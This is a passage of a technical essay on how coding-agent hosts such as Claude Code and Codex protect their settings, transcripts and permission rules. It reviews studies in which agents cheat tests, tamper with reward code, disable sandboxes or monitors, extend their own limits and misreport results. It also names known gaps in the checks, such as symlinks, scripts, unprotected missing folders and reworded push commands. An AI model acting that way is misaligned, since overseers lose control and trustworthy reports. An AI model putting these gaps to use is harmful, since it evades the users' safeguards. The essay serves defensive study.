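In auto mode, a call that a mod approves also usually runs without review by the classifier. An agent on a personal account that could freely edit an installed mod could therefore exempt itself from nearly every check described so far. Anderson's point about exempt programs applies to such a mod, which is part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny as the rest of it.

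The protected path gives one chance for that scrutiny, when Claude writes the file. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt and can read the code. In auto mode, the classifier decides, so one model judges whether another may write code that could later bypass the classifier. A user who asks for a mod that handles permissions would do better to switch to Manual mode first.

### The order of the checks

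Claude Code evaluates its ordinary permission rules in a fixed order, with deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first matching rule applies even if a later one is more specific, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

Claude Code checks for protected paths before it applies allow rules from settings files. Even if a user writes a rule that allows all edits in .claude, Claude Code still treats those edits according to the table above. If allow rules came first, one such rule would let the agent edit the file that contains the rules and add any other rule to it.

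Auto mode works through a longer sequence:

1. Claude Code applies any matching deny, ask or allow rule. An allow rule does not settle a write to a protected path, which goes on to the classifier.
2. It approves read-only actions and file edits in the working folder, again with an exception for protected paths.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke.

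An edit to the failing test's source file normally ends at step 2 without a model reviewing it, but an edit to the project's Claude settings reaches step 3 even though the file is in the same project.

Users can still approve more than one edit to the settings folder at a time. In September, the prompt for writing to .claude included an option to let Claude edit its own settings for the rest of the session. By November, Claude Code offered separate options for the project's folder and the one in the home directory. This is useful because the home folder affects every project, and a user who wants help with one project's settings doesn't need to let Claude edit the home folder.

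Anthropic also offers two stricter choices. In a session started with the "restricted" option, the classifier cannot approve any writes to protected paths. If the user turns on a setting that blocks writes outside the working folders, Claude's file-editing tools cannot change settings files in any permission mode.

The remaining weakness is how Claude Code recognises writes. It checks the path when Claude uses a file-editing tool, and the targets of common shell operations that send output to a file. But Anthropic warns that deny rules for files don't apply to a Python or Node script that opens the file itself, and it recommends the operating-system sandbox for that case. A protected-path check that relies on reading the command probably has the same limit. Codex protects fewer files than Claude Code but enforces that protection on every process inside its sandbox, whereas Claude Code depends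 more on recognising what a command will do.

### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is a folder entry that redirects programs to another file or folder. It gives a file a second path, which is a problem for any check based on paths. A request to edit notes/today.txt looks harmless, but if notes links to a settings folder, the write changes a settings file.

Claude Code checks permission rules against both the path Claude requested and the file that path resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does.

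Writes get further checks. If the requested path is itself a link, Claude's editing tools refuse the write and direct Claude to the real file. If the link is a folder further up the path, or if a shell command does the writing, Claude Code works out where the write would end up. If a link hides that the destination is a protected path, Claude Code applies the permission mode's usual rule for protected paths, except that auto mode asks the user instead of the classifier. This stricter treatment makes sense because the requested path is misleading about which file would be edited.

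Another program could also change the link after the check but before the write. When a Claude Code tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the place it checked. If Claude Code cannot determine where a path leads, its file tools reject the operation.

Some users keep their settings file elsewhere and put a symbolic link in its usual place, often so that they can track their settings in Git. Since November, Claude Code has also protected the file the link points to. On Linux, if the path to a protected folder contains a link, Codex covers the link with an empty placeholder so that nothing can be reached through it.

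### Gaps the vendors have closed

On 26 March 2026, OpenAI fixed a gap in how Codex protects a project's .codex folder. Codex required approval for edits to an existing folder, but if the project had none, the agent could create one with a settings file inside without approval. The fix protects the project's top-level .codex path on macOS and Linux even when nothing is there yet. OpenAI's note on the change gave no severity rating.

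The gap affected most projects, because they start without a .codex folder. In a later change, OpenAI kept the Linux protection for a missing .codex folder but did not apply it automatically to missing .git and .agents folders.

When OpenAI first made .codex read-only, to prepare for storing settings inside projects, the restriction worked only on macOS. The company said it planned to extend it to other operating systems.

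Anthropic's documentation lists similar corrections, also without severity ratings. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule that referred to a folder through a symbolic link did not cover the folder's real path. Version 2.1.269 began checking the files written by tee, a command that copies a program's output into a file.

In all of these cases the rule was sound, but some writes were never checked against it, which violated Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check. Each fix added one more case, which is a reason to prefer enforcement by the operating system, where fewer cases need separate treatment.

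### Settings that arrive with a project

A project can include settings. Teams use this to share permission rules, but a downloaded repository may also contain a stranger's settings. Claude Code gives managed settings the highest priority, and a project's value for the starting mode overrides the user's. Both hosts therefore ignore some settings when they come from a project.

Claude Code does not accept auto mode or bypassPermissions from the settings files in a project's folder. If those files specify bypassPermissions, a terminal session starts in Manual mode. If they specify auto mode, Claude Code also ignores the user's preference and uses its built-in default, which is usually auto mode. A user who prefers Manual mode can set it with a startup option, which overrides the settings files.

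Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them and asks whether to trust the folder. It applies deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent. It normally treats settings.local.json as the user's own file and applies its allow rules without the dialog, but if the file is tracked in Git, it treats those rules as the project's.

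Codex similarly loads a project's settings, hooks and rules only if the user has marked the project as trusted. Even then, according to OpenAI, it ignores ten settings and shows a warning at startup. These settings include the model provider's address, commands that run for notifications, and the destination of log exports. A project that could change them might send the user's credentials or logs elsewhere.

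The sandbox mode and approval policy are not among the ten, so a trusted project can apparently set both. This makes the read-only protection of .codex more important. Trust decisions protect the user from a stranger's files but do little about edits the agent makes in a project the user already trusts. Only the write protection covers that case, and the gap that OpenAI closed in March was in this protection.

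### Running without approvals

Turning approvals off removes different protections in the two hosts. A Codex user can turn off prompts but keep the workspace sandbox, which leaves the three folders read-only. Codex's full-access option also removes the sandbox, so the folders are no longer read-only.

Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode turns off both permission prompts and the protection of listed paths, so the agent can rewrite its permission rules, its hooks and the user's shell profile without review. Deny rules still block calls and ask rules still produce prompts, so a user can restore some protection by adding these rules. The dontAsk mode is safer for unattended work because it never prompts and refuses writes to protected paths.

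Plan mode is also weaker in sessions where bypassPermissions is available, even if it isn't active. In an interactive terminal, Claude Code still instructs Claude to plan without editing, but it doesn't block edits that Claude attempts.

Both companies advise users to run these modes only in an isolated environment such as a container. A container limits what the agent can reach during the session, but if it shares the project folder with the user's machine, any editor setting or Git hook the agent altered will still be there when the user next opens the project outside the container. OpenAI's example container also keeps Codex's configuration in storage that persists between runs, so a change to the settings could still apply after the user rebuilds the container.

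## What an agent can see of its own host

Claude Code protects its settings folder from writes, but Claude can usually read it. Anthropic puts file reads and text searches on a fixed list of tools that run without review, because they cannot change anything on the machine. OpenAI's ban on automating Codex also concerns operating the host, and its stated reason does not obviously apply to an agent that only reads Codex's settings or logs.

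Self-inspection here means reading the host, and self-modification means changing the settings, instructions, code or records that govern the agent. Self-inspection changes no permissions, but what the agent learns may affect its next action, and the agent may bring private material into a session where it does not belong.

### What there is to read

| What the agent reads | Why it might need to | What could go wrong |
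|---|---|---|
| The host's window | To find out why the display is garbled or a session looks stuck | The agent's own output and the user's prompts return to it as input |
| Stored instructions | To follow them, or to find two that conflict | Notes about the user or another project spread to unrelated work |
| Permission rules | To explain a refusal and find an allowed route | The agent learns which actions get little checking |
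| The host's source code | To diagnose a fault or write an extension | The agent learns exactly how each check works and what it misses |
| Transcripts of sessions | To resume earlier work | Passwords and other sessions' data enter the present session |
| Logs | To trace a failed connection or an unexpected denial | Logs can hold the same secrets, and show what goes unrecorded |

Explaining a refusal is probably the most common of these uses. Suppose auto mode blocks a download that the agent attempts for the failing test. The denial usually names a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration" in Anthropic's example. Claude can tell the user which rule it was, and the user can add the package source to the trusted destinations if it belongs there. Without the name, the user would have to guess what to change, and Claude might waste several attempts on variations of the same command.

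Many of the host's files are in the user's home directory, outside the project. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time Claude uses its file tools to read outside the working folders. The user can allow or refuse only that read, or apply the choice to all later reads too. A user who allows all later reads because Claude needs a neighbouring code library apparently also lets it read the host's transcripts. Background sessions and non-interactive runs allow these reads without showing the prompt.

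### A screenshot that contains the host

Looking at the host's window can mislead an agent even if it never clicks there. Suppose the agent has repaired the test and wants to check that the app now opens:

1. Claude has already written in the terminal that a missing package probably caused the failure. The terminal also shows the output of several commands and an approval prompt.
2. Claude requests a screenshot to look at the app.
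3. The terminal is beside the app, so the picture includes the terminal's text.
4. The host sends the picture to the model as a new observation of the machine.
5. The model reads its own guess as text on a screen, and may take it for something the machine has reported.
6. Whatever the model writes next also appears in the terminal, ready for the next screenshot.

Seeing its own guess on the screen gives the model no new evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test's output raised the model's odds that the package was missing from even to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. If the model then counted its displayed guess as a separate observation of equal weight, the odds would rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. Counting one more screenshot of the guess in the same way would raise them to 27 to 8, or 77%, without any further check of the package.

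An approval prompt is meant for the user, but in a screenshot it becomes more text telling Claude what to press. The terminal may also show a hostile instruction from a web page that Claude read earlier. The host first delivered that text labeled as a tool result, but in a screenshot it appears without the label, mixed with everything else on the screen.

Claude Code prevents this at step 3 by keeping its terminal window out of Claude's screenshots. In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation said this was done so that prompts on the screen cannot feed back into the model and Claude never sees its own output. Claude Code hides other apps from the screen unless the user has approved them. The terminal has to stay visible because the user follows the session there, but the operating system lets Claude Code leave it out of the screenshots.

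The exclusion applies only to pictures. The same text is in the session's transcript, and a shell command can copy the contents of a tmux pane. A transcript is less likely to confuse the model, since each entry records who wrote it.

For the desktop app, Anthropic's Cowork page warned in November that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in approved apps, and advised users to close sensitive files first. It did not mention excluding the app's own window from what Claude can see. Users who want to avoid feedback from that window should probably keep it out of view when Claude takes over the full screen.

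Excluding the terminal window from computer use makes display faults harder to diagnose. If a prompt is garbled, Claude cannot look at it on the screen, so the user has to describe the fault or send a picture. A picture is safer than a live view because the user chooses what it shows and Claude receives it once.

### Secrets in transcripts

Anthropic says Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default so that users can resume sessions. According to Anthropic's guide to the .claude folder, these files record anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text. They are unencrypted, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Those permissions keep out other users of the machine, but the agent can normally read the files because it runs with their owner's rights.

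A password can therefore remain in a transcript after the task that needed it has ended. Suppose a session on another project printed a database password last week. If the agent repairing the failing test searches old transcripts for a similar error, it may read the password into its own session, which may have network access that the first one lacked. A rule against reading the original password file doesn't cover the copy in the transcript.

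Anthropic advises users to block the agent from reading credential files, so that fewer secrets reach the transcripts, and to keep transcripts for a shorter time. Users can also turn transcripts off. Heap snapshots, copies of the host's memory that a user can save for debugging, contain the full conversation and any credentials the host held. Neither the automatic cleanup nor Claude Code's command for clearing a project's data removes them.

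Auto mode adds controls on where secrets go. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from printing a live credential into the transcript. It also stops Claude from putting a transcript's contents into a commit, a pull request or a published package unless the user has named both the source and the destination. This rule also applies to private repositories.

A host can also restrict what the agent receives when it looks at old sessions. Claude Code has a command that drafts a list of trusted destinations for auto mode. According to Anthropic, it extracts network hosts, cloud storage names and command names from the commands Claude ran in the project's recent sessions, but never reads the user's messages. If the user lets it scan the shell history, it takes only the first word of each command. A host could answer many of an agent's questions about past sessions with similar extracts, without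 giving it the raw files.

### Reading a record and altering it

As of November 2026, auto mode's default rules block Claude from writing to session transcripts, directly or through a shell command, but not from reading them. Anthropic announced the restriction in a release note as a rule against "tampering with session transcript files". Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* dates the release to about 7–8 July 2026.

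Reading a transcript and altering it are treated differently because later checks rely on the transcript. If an agent reads it and then attempts something harmful, the host can still check the attempt, but if the agent has altered it, the check itself may go wrong. Auto mode's classifier rereads the transcript to find limits the user has stated, such as "don't push", and it accepts some approvals the user gives in conversation. An agent that deleted such a limit or inserted such an approval would in effect be forging the user's instructions. The rule also protects the lines of metadata that Claude Code appends to the transcript for its own checks.

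A false entry in the stored transcript is most dangerous when someone resumes a session, because the host rebuilds the conversation from that transcript. The user may also read the transcript to find out what happened, and the false entry would mislead them.

Limits stated in a transcript are not very secure. The host compacts long conversations, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message in which the user stated a limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

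SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring system, also relies on Claude Code's transcripts, and reads only what has been added since its last pass. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter* explains that this is safe because Claude Code only appends to a transcript. If an agent changed an earlier line, SkyWalking would miss the change but would still have the original if it had already collected it. This is a good reason to keep a copy where the agent cannot write. Anthropic lets developers who build on its software store transcripts elsewhere, and lists compliance and audit among the uses.

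Transcripts are in the protected .claude folder, so the usual rules for protected paths should apply to them outside auto mode. In bypassPermissions mode, writes to them go ahead, so a transcript from such a session is weaker evidence of what the agent did.

An agent can also use reading to prepare for a forbidden action. The programmer Simon Willison published a copy of auto mode's default rules in March 2026. They allowed read-only operations unless the transcript gave clear evidence that the agent was using them to scout for something blocked. This exception can have little effect on ordinary file reads, because Claude Code approves most of them without consulting the classifier and omits them from the history it sends when the classifier reviews a later action.

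*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) makes a similar distinction when testing coding agents. An agent may open the files that contain the tests. The paper counts the agent as cheating only if its code then returns the expected answers without computing them.

### Whether the agent should know the rules

Anthropic is fairly open about its safeguards. One command prints all of the classifier's default rules, and another prints the rules in force after the user's changes. An agent with a shell could presumably run both.

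The main argument for openness is that a sound boundary works even if the agent knows all about it. The .git folder in a Codex project is read-only whether or not the agent has read the documentation. Cryptographers likewise assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key.

A host's workings are also hard to keep secret. OpenAI has published the code of Codex's Linux sandbox. Claude Code's source code leaked, and the blogger Blake Crosley reported that its module for checking shell commands has 2,592 lines. An agent can also learn rules by trying actions and seeing which ones the host denies. Claude Code limits this in interactive sessions by pausing auto mode and asking the user for approval again after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. In a non-interactive run with nobody to ask, Claude keeps working after the limit.

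An agent is also more useful when it can see the rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes Claude looking for another approach after an action is blocked, which should be easier if Claude can see what the rule forbids.

The argument for withholding details is that many checks have gaps. Anthropic warns, for example, that a rule requiring approval before a Git push misses some ways of writing the command. Users need this warning to add a stronger check. But an agent that reads it learns how to avoid the approval prompt, and might do so with no hostile purpose, just because that form of the command works. Hiding the warning from agents would be difficult, since it is on a public web page. It is better to close the gap with a hook that inspects the whole command or a restriction that the operating system enforces.

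Credentials, test answers, and an auditor's choice of which sessions to examine are worth keeping secret because they lose their value once the agent has them. It is safest to keep such information off any machine the agent can read. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, copies its grading rubric into the agent's container only after the agent's turn ends. It also takes the grade from the grader's own output, so the agent cannot forge one by leaving a file behind. The benchmark's documentation describes these safeguards in full, but an agent that had read it still could not find the rubric during its turn.

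### Whether access changes behaviour

No study or system card from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether agents behave differently when they can read their own host's rules, code or logs. The nearest evidence comes from coding tests in which agents could see how their work would be scored.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. They told the agents to follow the written task, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When agents could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects. The researchers then varied the access:

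- Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero, but agents also did worse on the original, unaltered tasks.
- Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented edits. This worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop agents from writing code that recognised a test and returned the answer it wanted.

The near-zero figure is weak evidence about the agents' inclinations, because an agent can hardly satisfy a wrong test it has never seen. The read-only result is more useful for host design because it suggests that write protection stops one kind of misuse but not the kinds that depend on reading.

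On an easier set of tasks, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain if a test was flawed reduced its cheating from 92% to 1%. An agent that can read its host's rules may likewise behave better if the host also gives it instructions for when a rule blocks its task.

A comparison in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points to the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often, in at least 30% of runs, on another set where it could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and brought the idea to the model's attention. But it adds that the second set may have been harder, and that the two sets used different software to run the model.

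Both studies used models from 2025 and information about scoring, so they are indirect evidence about permission rules in current hosts. A direct experiment would give the same agents the same blocked tasks with the host's rules hidden, with the rules readable, and with both the rules and a list of known gaps readable. It would need to count the tasks agents finished by an allowed route and their attempts to get around a block, since giving agents more information could increase both.

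## Why agents alter their own restrictions, and how often

An agent that can reach its host's settings still needs a reason to change them. Suppose the agent repairing the failing test finds its download blocked and edits config.toml to allow network access. There are three likely causes:

- The agent followed an injected instruction to make the edit, for example from a web page about the failing test.
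- The setting blocked the task, so the agent changed it as it would have changed a line of faulty code.
- The agent has a lasting preference for looser rules and acts on it when it can, whatever the task.

An agent may make the same edit to its restrictions because of a prompt injection, an obstacle to its task, or a lasting preference, and each cause would need a different remedy. Removing the hostile text should end an injection, and an approved way to download a package the agent needs should remove the obstacle. A lasting preference would survive both changes and lead to edits that no task required. Few published experiments vary these conditions, so readers usually have to infer the cause from what the agent wrote at the time.

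No laboratory or research group appears to have published how often current agents change their own host applications in ordinary work. Published rates mostly cover older models, changes to a task's scoring, or limits outside the host. Only changes to the host bear directly on the question, so what the agent changed matters in each case.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

*RiOSWorld*, a 2025 benchmark by Yang, Shao and colleagues, provides the largest set of figures on injection into agents that use a screen. It tested ten models on 492 risky tasks in a virtual machine. In 50 of the tasks, hostile text on the screen was meant to make the agent do something risky, and on average the models did it in 88.9% of cases. In another 23, the user pointed the agent to a file that contained harmful instructions. The average there was 33.3%, ranging from 4.4% for Llama 3.2 to 69.6% for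 GPT-4o mini.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. The researchers favoured tasks that often triggered the risk and changed some to trigger it more easily. They also report no matched runs without the hostile text. But the results show that models from 2024 and early 2025 readily followed instructions they found on a screen. The agents changed files and apps inside the virtual machine, and none of the tasks involved their host.

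*From Approval to Abuse* (2026) studies an injection aimed at the host's permissions. The attacker controls some text in a repository but cannot modify the host or its rules. The study tests whether that text can lead a coding agent, during a routine task, to ask the user for a standing permission broader than the task needs, and what the agent could then do with it. If the attack works, the user changes the host's rules through the normal permission prompt.

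Such a request might not look odd. The paper cites an Anthropic figure that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had set a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. But the paper's second stage assumes that the user has approved the request, so it measures the consequences of a careless approval, not how often users give one.

A host application can also let an agent change its own restrictions without the user. *Takedown* (2025) found a coding agent that could overwrite the file containing its approval setting.

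### Restrictions that block the task

In the same benchmark, agents also tried to get past a restriction when no attacker was involved. In 33 tasks, a website presented a reCAPTCHA, a check meant to keep automated programs out, which the user had not authorised the agent to deal with. On average, a judging model found that agents intended to pass the check in 74.6% of cases, and they succeeded in 37.5%. Yang and colleagues give a typical explanation from an agent: "To complete the user's instruction, I need to pass the reCAPTCHA verification." Because the check belonged to a website, this is only indirect evidence of how agents treat the application that runs them, but an agent that reasoned the same way about an approval prompt would approve its own action.

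An older case comes from *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes a system that Sakana AI and university researchers built to generate research ideas, write and run experiments, and draft papers. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run, it also kept launching copies of itself until a person had to step in.

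*AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that the researchers had given the system two hours to complete its runs. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) repeats the observation, again without saying how often it happened. The system changed a limit on its experiments but not its permissions. It was allowed to edit the code that contained the limit, so it broke no technical barrier. Anyone who asks an agent to improve a file should expect it to treat a limit written in that file as open to change.

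*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) comes closer to a host's controls and gives a rate. STOP is a short program that asks a language model to improve a piece of code, and the researchers had it improve itself. They put a sandbox switch in the program and collected 10,000 independent rewrites from each of two models. In a second version, a comment beside the switch told the model not to change it. The researchers then searched the rewrites for text that indicated code running outside the sandbox. The table gives the number they found per 10,000 rewrites:

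| Model and version of the program | Rewrites outside the sandbox | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no warning | 42 | 31 to 57 |
| GPT-4, warning | 46 | 35 to 61 |
| GPT-3.5, no warning | 12 | 7 to 21 |
| GPT-3.5, warning | 17 | 11 to 27 |

The warning made no statistically significant difference. When the models commented on removing the sandbox, they gave reasons such as efficiency. This fits the obstacle explanation better than a preference for running without a sandbox. The paper cautions that "intent" is poorly defined for a model.

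This experiment is more directly relevant than most because a sandbox switch is the kind of control a host holds. Besides its age, the experiment has two weaknesses. The text search counted a rewrite whether or not it would have worked, and the switch was inside the code that the researchers had asked the models to rewrite, whereas Codex keeps its settings folder read-only.

Even a rate below 1% matters for an agent that acts all day. At GPT-4's rate of 0.42%, 165 independent rewrites have about a 50% chance of removing the sandbox at least once.

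Selection for performance can raise a low rate of violations. STOP also had limits on how many times a program could call the model or test a solution. When the researchers did not strictly enforce these limits, most of the generated programs kept to them at first. But programs that ignored the limits performed better, so the improvement process built on those programs. This could happen without the model having any preference for breaking limits, as long as it occasionally proposed a program that did.

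The newest measurement is *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), whose author fixed the design before the first run. Four coding agents worked with their permission prompts off, in a container that could reach only the vendor's service and a local stand-in for an outside service. Some runs included a 278-word rules file, saved under names such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. An enforcement gate backed up the boundary in 90 steps, and an agent tried to cross the boundary in five of them, three without the rules file and two with it.

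Five attempts in 90 steps is a rate of 5.6%. If the steps were independent, the 95% interval would be about 2% to 12%, but the true uncertainty is probably greater because all the steps came from only four agents. A difference of one attempt is no evidence of whether the file helped. The agents were also trying to get past a gate, which is less serious than changing its settings.

However, one agent's score on the author's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% when the file was present, because the agent added a requirement that was not in the task. The agent's own tests passed, and it reported the task complete.

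### When an agent would rewrite its own goal

There is more theory than experiment on lasting preferences. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent that can rewrite itself has an incentive to do so. Their agent has a utility function, which gives each history of events a score between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will have from the next step on, so it can replace its goal.

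Whether a replacement pays depends on which function the agent uses to judge the future. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the histories after one, two and three steps, and u₁ the function the agent starts with. An agent that judges each future moment by the function it will have by then maximises the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

An agent that judges everything by its present function maximises the expected value of

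u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

In the first sum, the agent chooses u₂, u₃ and the rest. If it picks a function that gives every history a score of 1, the total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No other choice gives a higher total, whatever happens in the world. The second sum doesn't include the new function, so the agent gains nothing from that function's high scores.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that finds a bug through which it can set its own utility to 1. As an invented example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and good play earns 0.6 a step, for a discounted total of 6. After the switch, the program no longer has a reason to play well, and its moves earn only 0.1 a step by the original function. If the program evaluates the switch with its future function, switching is worth 10, which is more than 6, so it switches. If it uses its present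 function, switching is worth 0.6 for the current move and 0.9 for all later ones, a total of 1.5, so it keeps its goal.

The paper proves general results for three types of agent:

| Type of agent | Function used to judge the future | Does it foresee how a change will alter its actions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | The result is the same either way | Gains from replacing its goal |
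| Ignorant | The present one | No | Indifferent to changes, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | Yes | Makes only changes that leave its actions equally good by its original goal |

The proof for the realistic agent supposes that it adopted a new version of itself that would act worse, by the original function, after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the new version would have a lower expected value than the old one. An agent that chooses optimally would therefore not have adopted it. The same argument applies at each later step. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster, but it has no incentive to adopt a goal that would make it act worse by its current goal.

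### Why this does not settle the case of permissions

The theorem is about goals, and a permission is not a goal. Network access, for instance, determines which actions are available to the agent. Let A be the set of actions the host allows, and B a larger set that contains everything in A and more. If Q(a) is the expected value of an action by the agent's present utility function, then

max Q(a) over B ≥ max Q(a) over A.

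Adding options cannot make the best available option worse. An agent that would never change its goal can therefore still gain from loosening its permissions, if a newly available action serves that goal better and the change has little downside. The theorem does not rule out this incentive.

The utility function could penalise unauthorised changes heavily enough to cancel the gain from making them. Everitt and colleagues regard it as an advantage that their realistic agent keeps its goal without such a penalty. Preventing the agent from changing its permissions would require either the penalty or a host that blocks the change.

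Letting the agent ask for permission also reduces its incentive to bypass a restriction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a repaired test is worth 1, and that the agent's chance of repairing it is 60% without the download and 90% with it. Changing the setting without asking adds 0.3 in expected value. If the user agrees with probability *q*, asking adds 0.3*q*, so bypassing the user gains only 0.3(1 − *q*) over asking. That difference is 0.03 for a request users grant nine times in ten, and close to 0.3 for one they almost always refuse. A good approval process removes most of the incentive to break rules for harmless actions, but little of it for the actions the rules exist to stop.

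The paper states another limit in a footnote. The chess program might leave its utility function alone and instead alter the chessboard software to report wins. The theorem does not rule this out because it covers changes to the function, not to the information the function receives. Agents that edit a task's tests or scoring code do something similar.

Nor is a stable goal always welcome. If the designers specified the goal wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

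Applying this to present agents takes some care, because a language model has no explicit utility function, does not choose optimally, and often fails to foresee what an edit will do. An agent that changes a shell startup file to get one command working, and ignores the effect on later sessions, is closest to the ignorant type in the table.

### Dispositions that training can produce

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether training could make a model prone to tampering. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming them, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a new task with access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also altered tests that would have revealed the change. A model without this training did not tamper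 in 100,000 trials.

The comparison makes this experiment better evidence about cause than most of the others. It suggests that a model rewarded for small infractions can go on to commit a larger one it never practised. But the model changed its scoring, not the application running it, and did so in an artificial setting after training that the researchers had designed to bring out the behaviour. The 0.14% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would loosen its permissions.

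### Agents built to rewrite themselves

Some research systems are built to modify themselves. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that had a command-line tool and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from a growing archive received the logs of its own benchmark results, proposed an improvement, and edited its own code to implement it. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. The underlying language model stayed the same.

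The best agent solved 50.0% of a set of software tasks, up from 20.0%, because of changes such as finer control over file edits and several attempts at each task. A control version, in which the original agent made all the modifications, improved at first and then levelled off.

These agents rewrote the code that carries out the model's tool calls, which is part of a host's job. The researchers kept the rest of that job out of the agents' reach by confining each agent to a sandbox, limiting the time of every run, and preventing the agents from editing the process that chose which of them to keep. The researchers also kept the full history of changes for review, and they report no harmful or malicious behaviour. The results show that an agent can usefully rewrite much of its own code while its restrictions stay fixed.

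A smaller experiment in the same paper went less well. The underlying model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. Their software marked every real use of a tool, then checked the model's plain text for those marks, which would show that the model had imitated a tool's use. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a genuine but partial solution. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the marks, despite instructions not to change them.

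In that case the agent defeated its task's scoring by changing its own code, which it had permission to do. It didn't change the sandbox or any permission. The paper describes one such lineage and gives no rate, but it says that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking code. This agrees with the METR comparison of tasks with and without visible scoring.

Later systems can change more of their own parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. The designer of such a system has to decide explicitly which parts count as restrictions, because what the agent can edit no longer determines this.

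Agents can also drift without editing any rule. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls this misevolution and examines it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. For example, an agent might store the approaches that earned good feedback and reuse them where they do harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests how memory affects later behaviour by counting the same models' unsafe responses with and without such accumulated experience. A check on settings files would miss this kind of drift, because every permission in the host could stay as the user had set it.

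### Laboratories' reports

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Astra's system card. OpenAI also describes Astra there as better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

This result is more relevant than most benchmarks because it covers many tasks and Codex is a real host. But the ratio does not show how often flags occurred, since a fall from 20 flags to 10 and a fall from 2,000 to 1,000 would both count as half. The flags also cover misaligned behaviour in general, so they do not show how many cases, if any, involved the host's settings. OpenAI adds that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results reveal.

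Incident reports describe real events but rarely give the number of ordinary runs without an incident. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that METR's database held as many as 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. That count combines many kinds of conduct, and there is no total number of runs to compare it with.

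According to OpenAI, its models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and reached outside systems. That incident involved limits around the evaluation, not the settings of a host application. In October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that two agents had disabled or weakened internal monitoring during coding jobs. The company could not yet say whether the agents had followed instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring.

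### What computer-use benchmarks leave out

Yang and colleagues sort their 492 tasks into 13 kinds of risk. Six come from the agent's surroundings, such as phishing sites, pop-ups and hostile text. Seven come from the user, such as requests for malicious code or careless handling of private data. None concerns what the agent does to the application that runs it.

The nearest category, harmful operations on the operating system, has 30 tasks. On average, the models completed the damaging operation in 84.0% of them. But the user asks for the operation in these tasks, so they measure whether an agent refuses a bad request, not whether it would loosen a restriction the user wanted to keep.

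An agent could also alter its restrictions by accident, without any instruction, obstacle or preference leading it to do so. In the pop-up tasks, agents usually tried to close a pop-up, but their clicks were imprecise and often landed on the pop-up itself. A misplaced click near an approval prompt could likewise approve something, and a study that counted only deliberate attempts would miss such accidents.

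The benchmark's design would make it difficult to add a test of how agents treat the host, the program that runs them. The model receives a screenshot and returns code that moves the pointer and presses keys inside the virtual machine. The host appears to sit outside that machine, so the agent cannot find the host's window or settings there. The test would need a working copy of a host inside the machine, with approval prompts, a settings file and logs.

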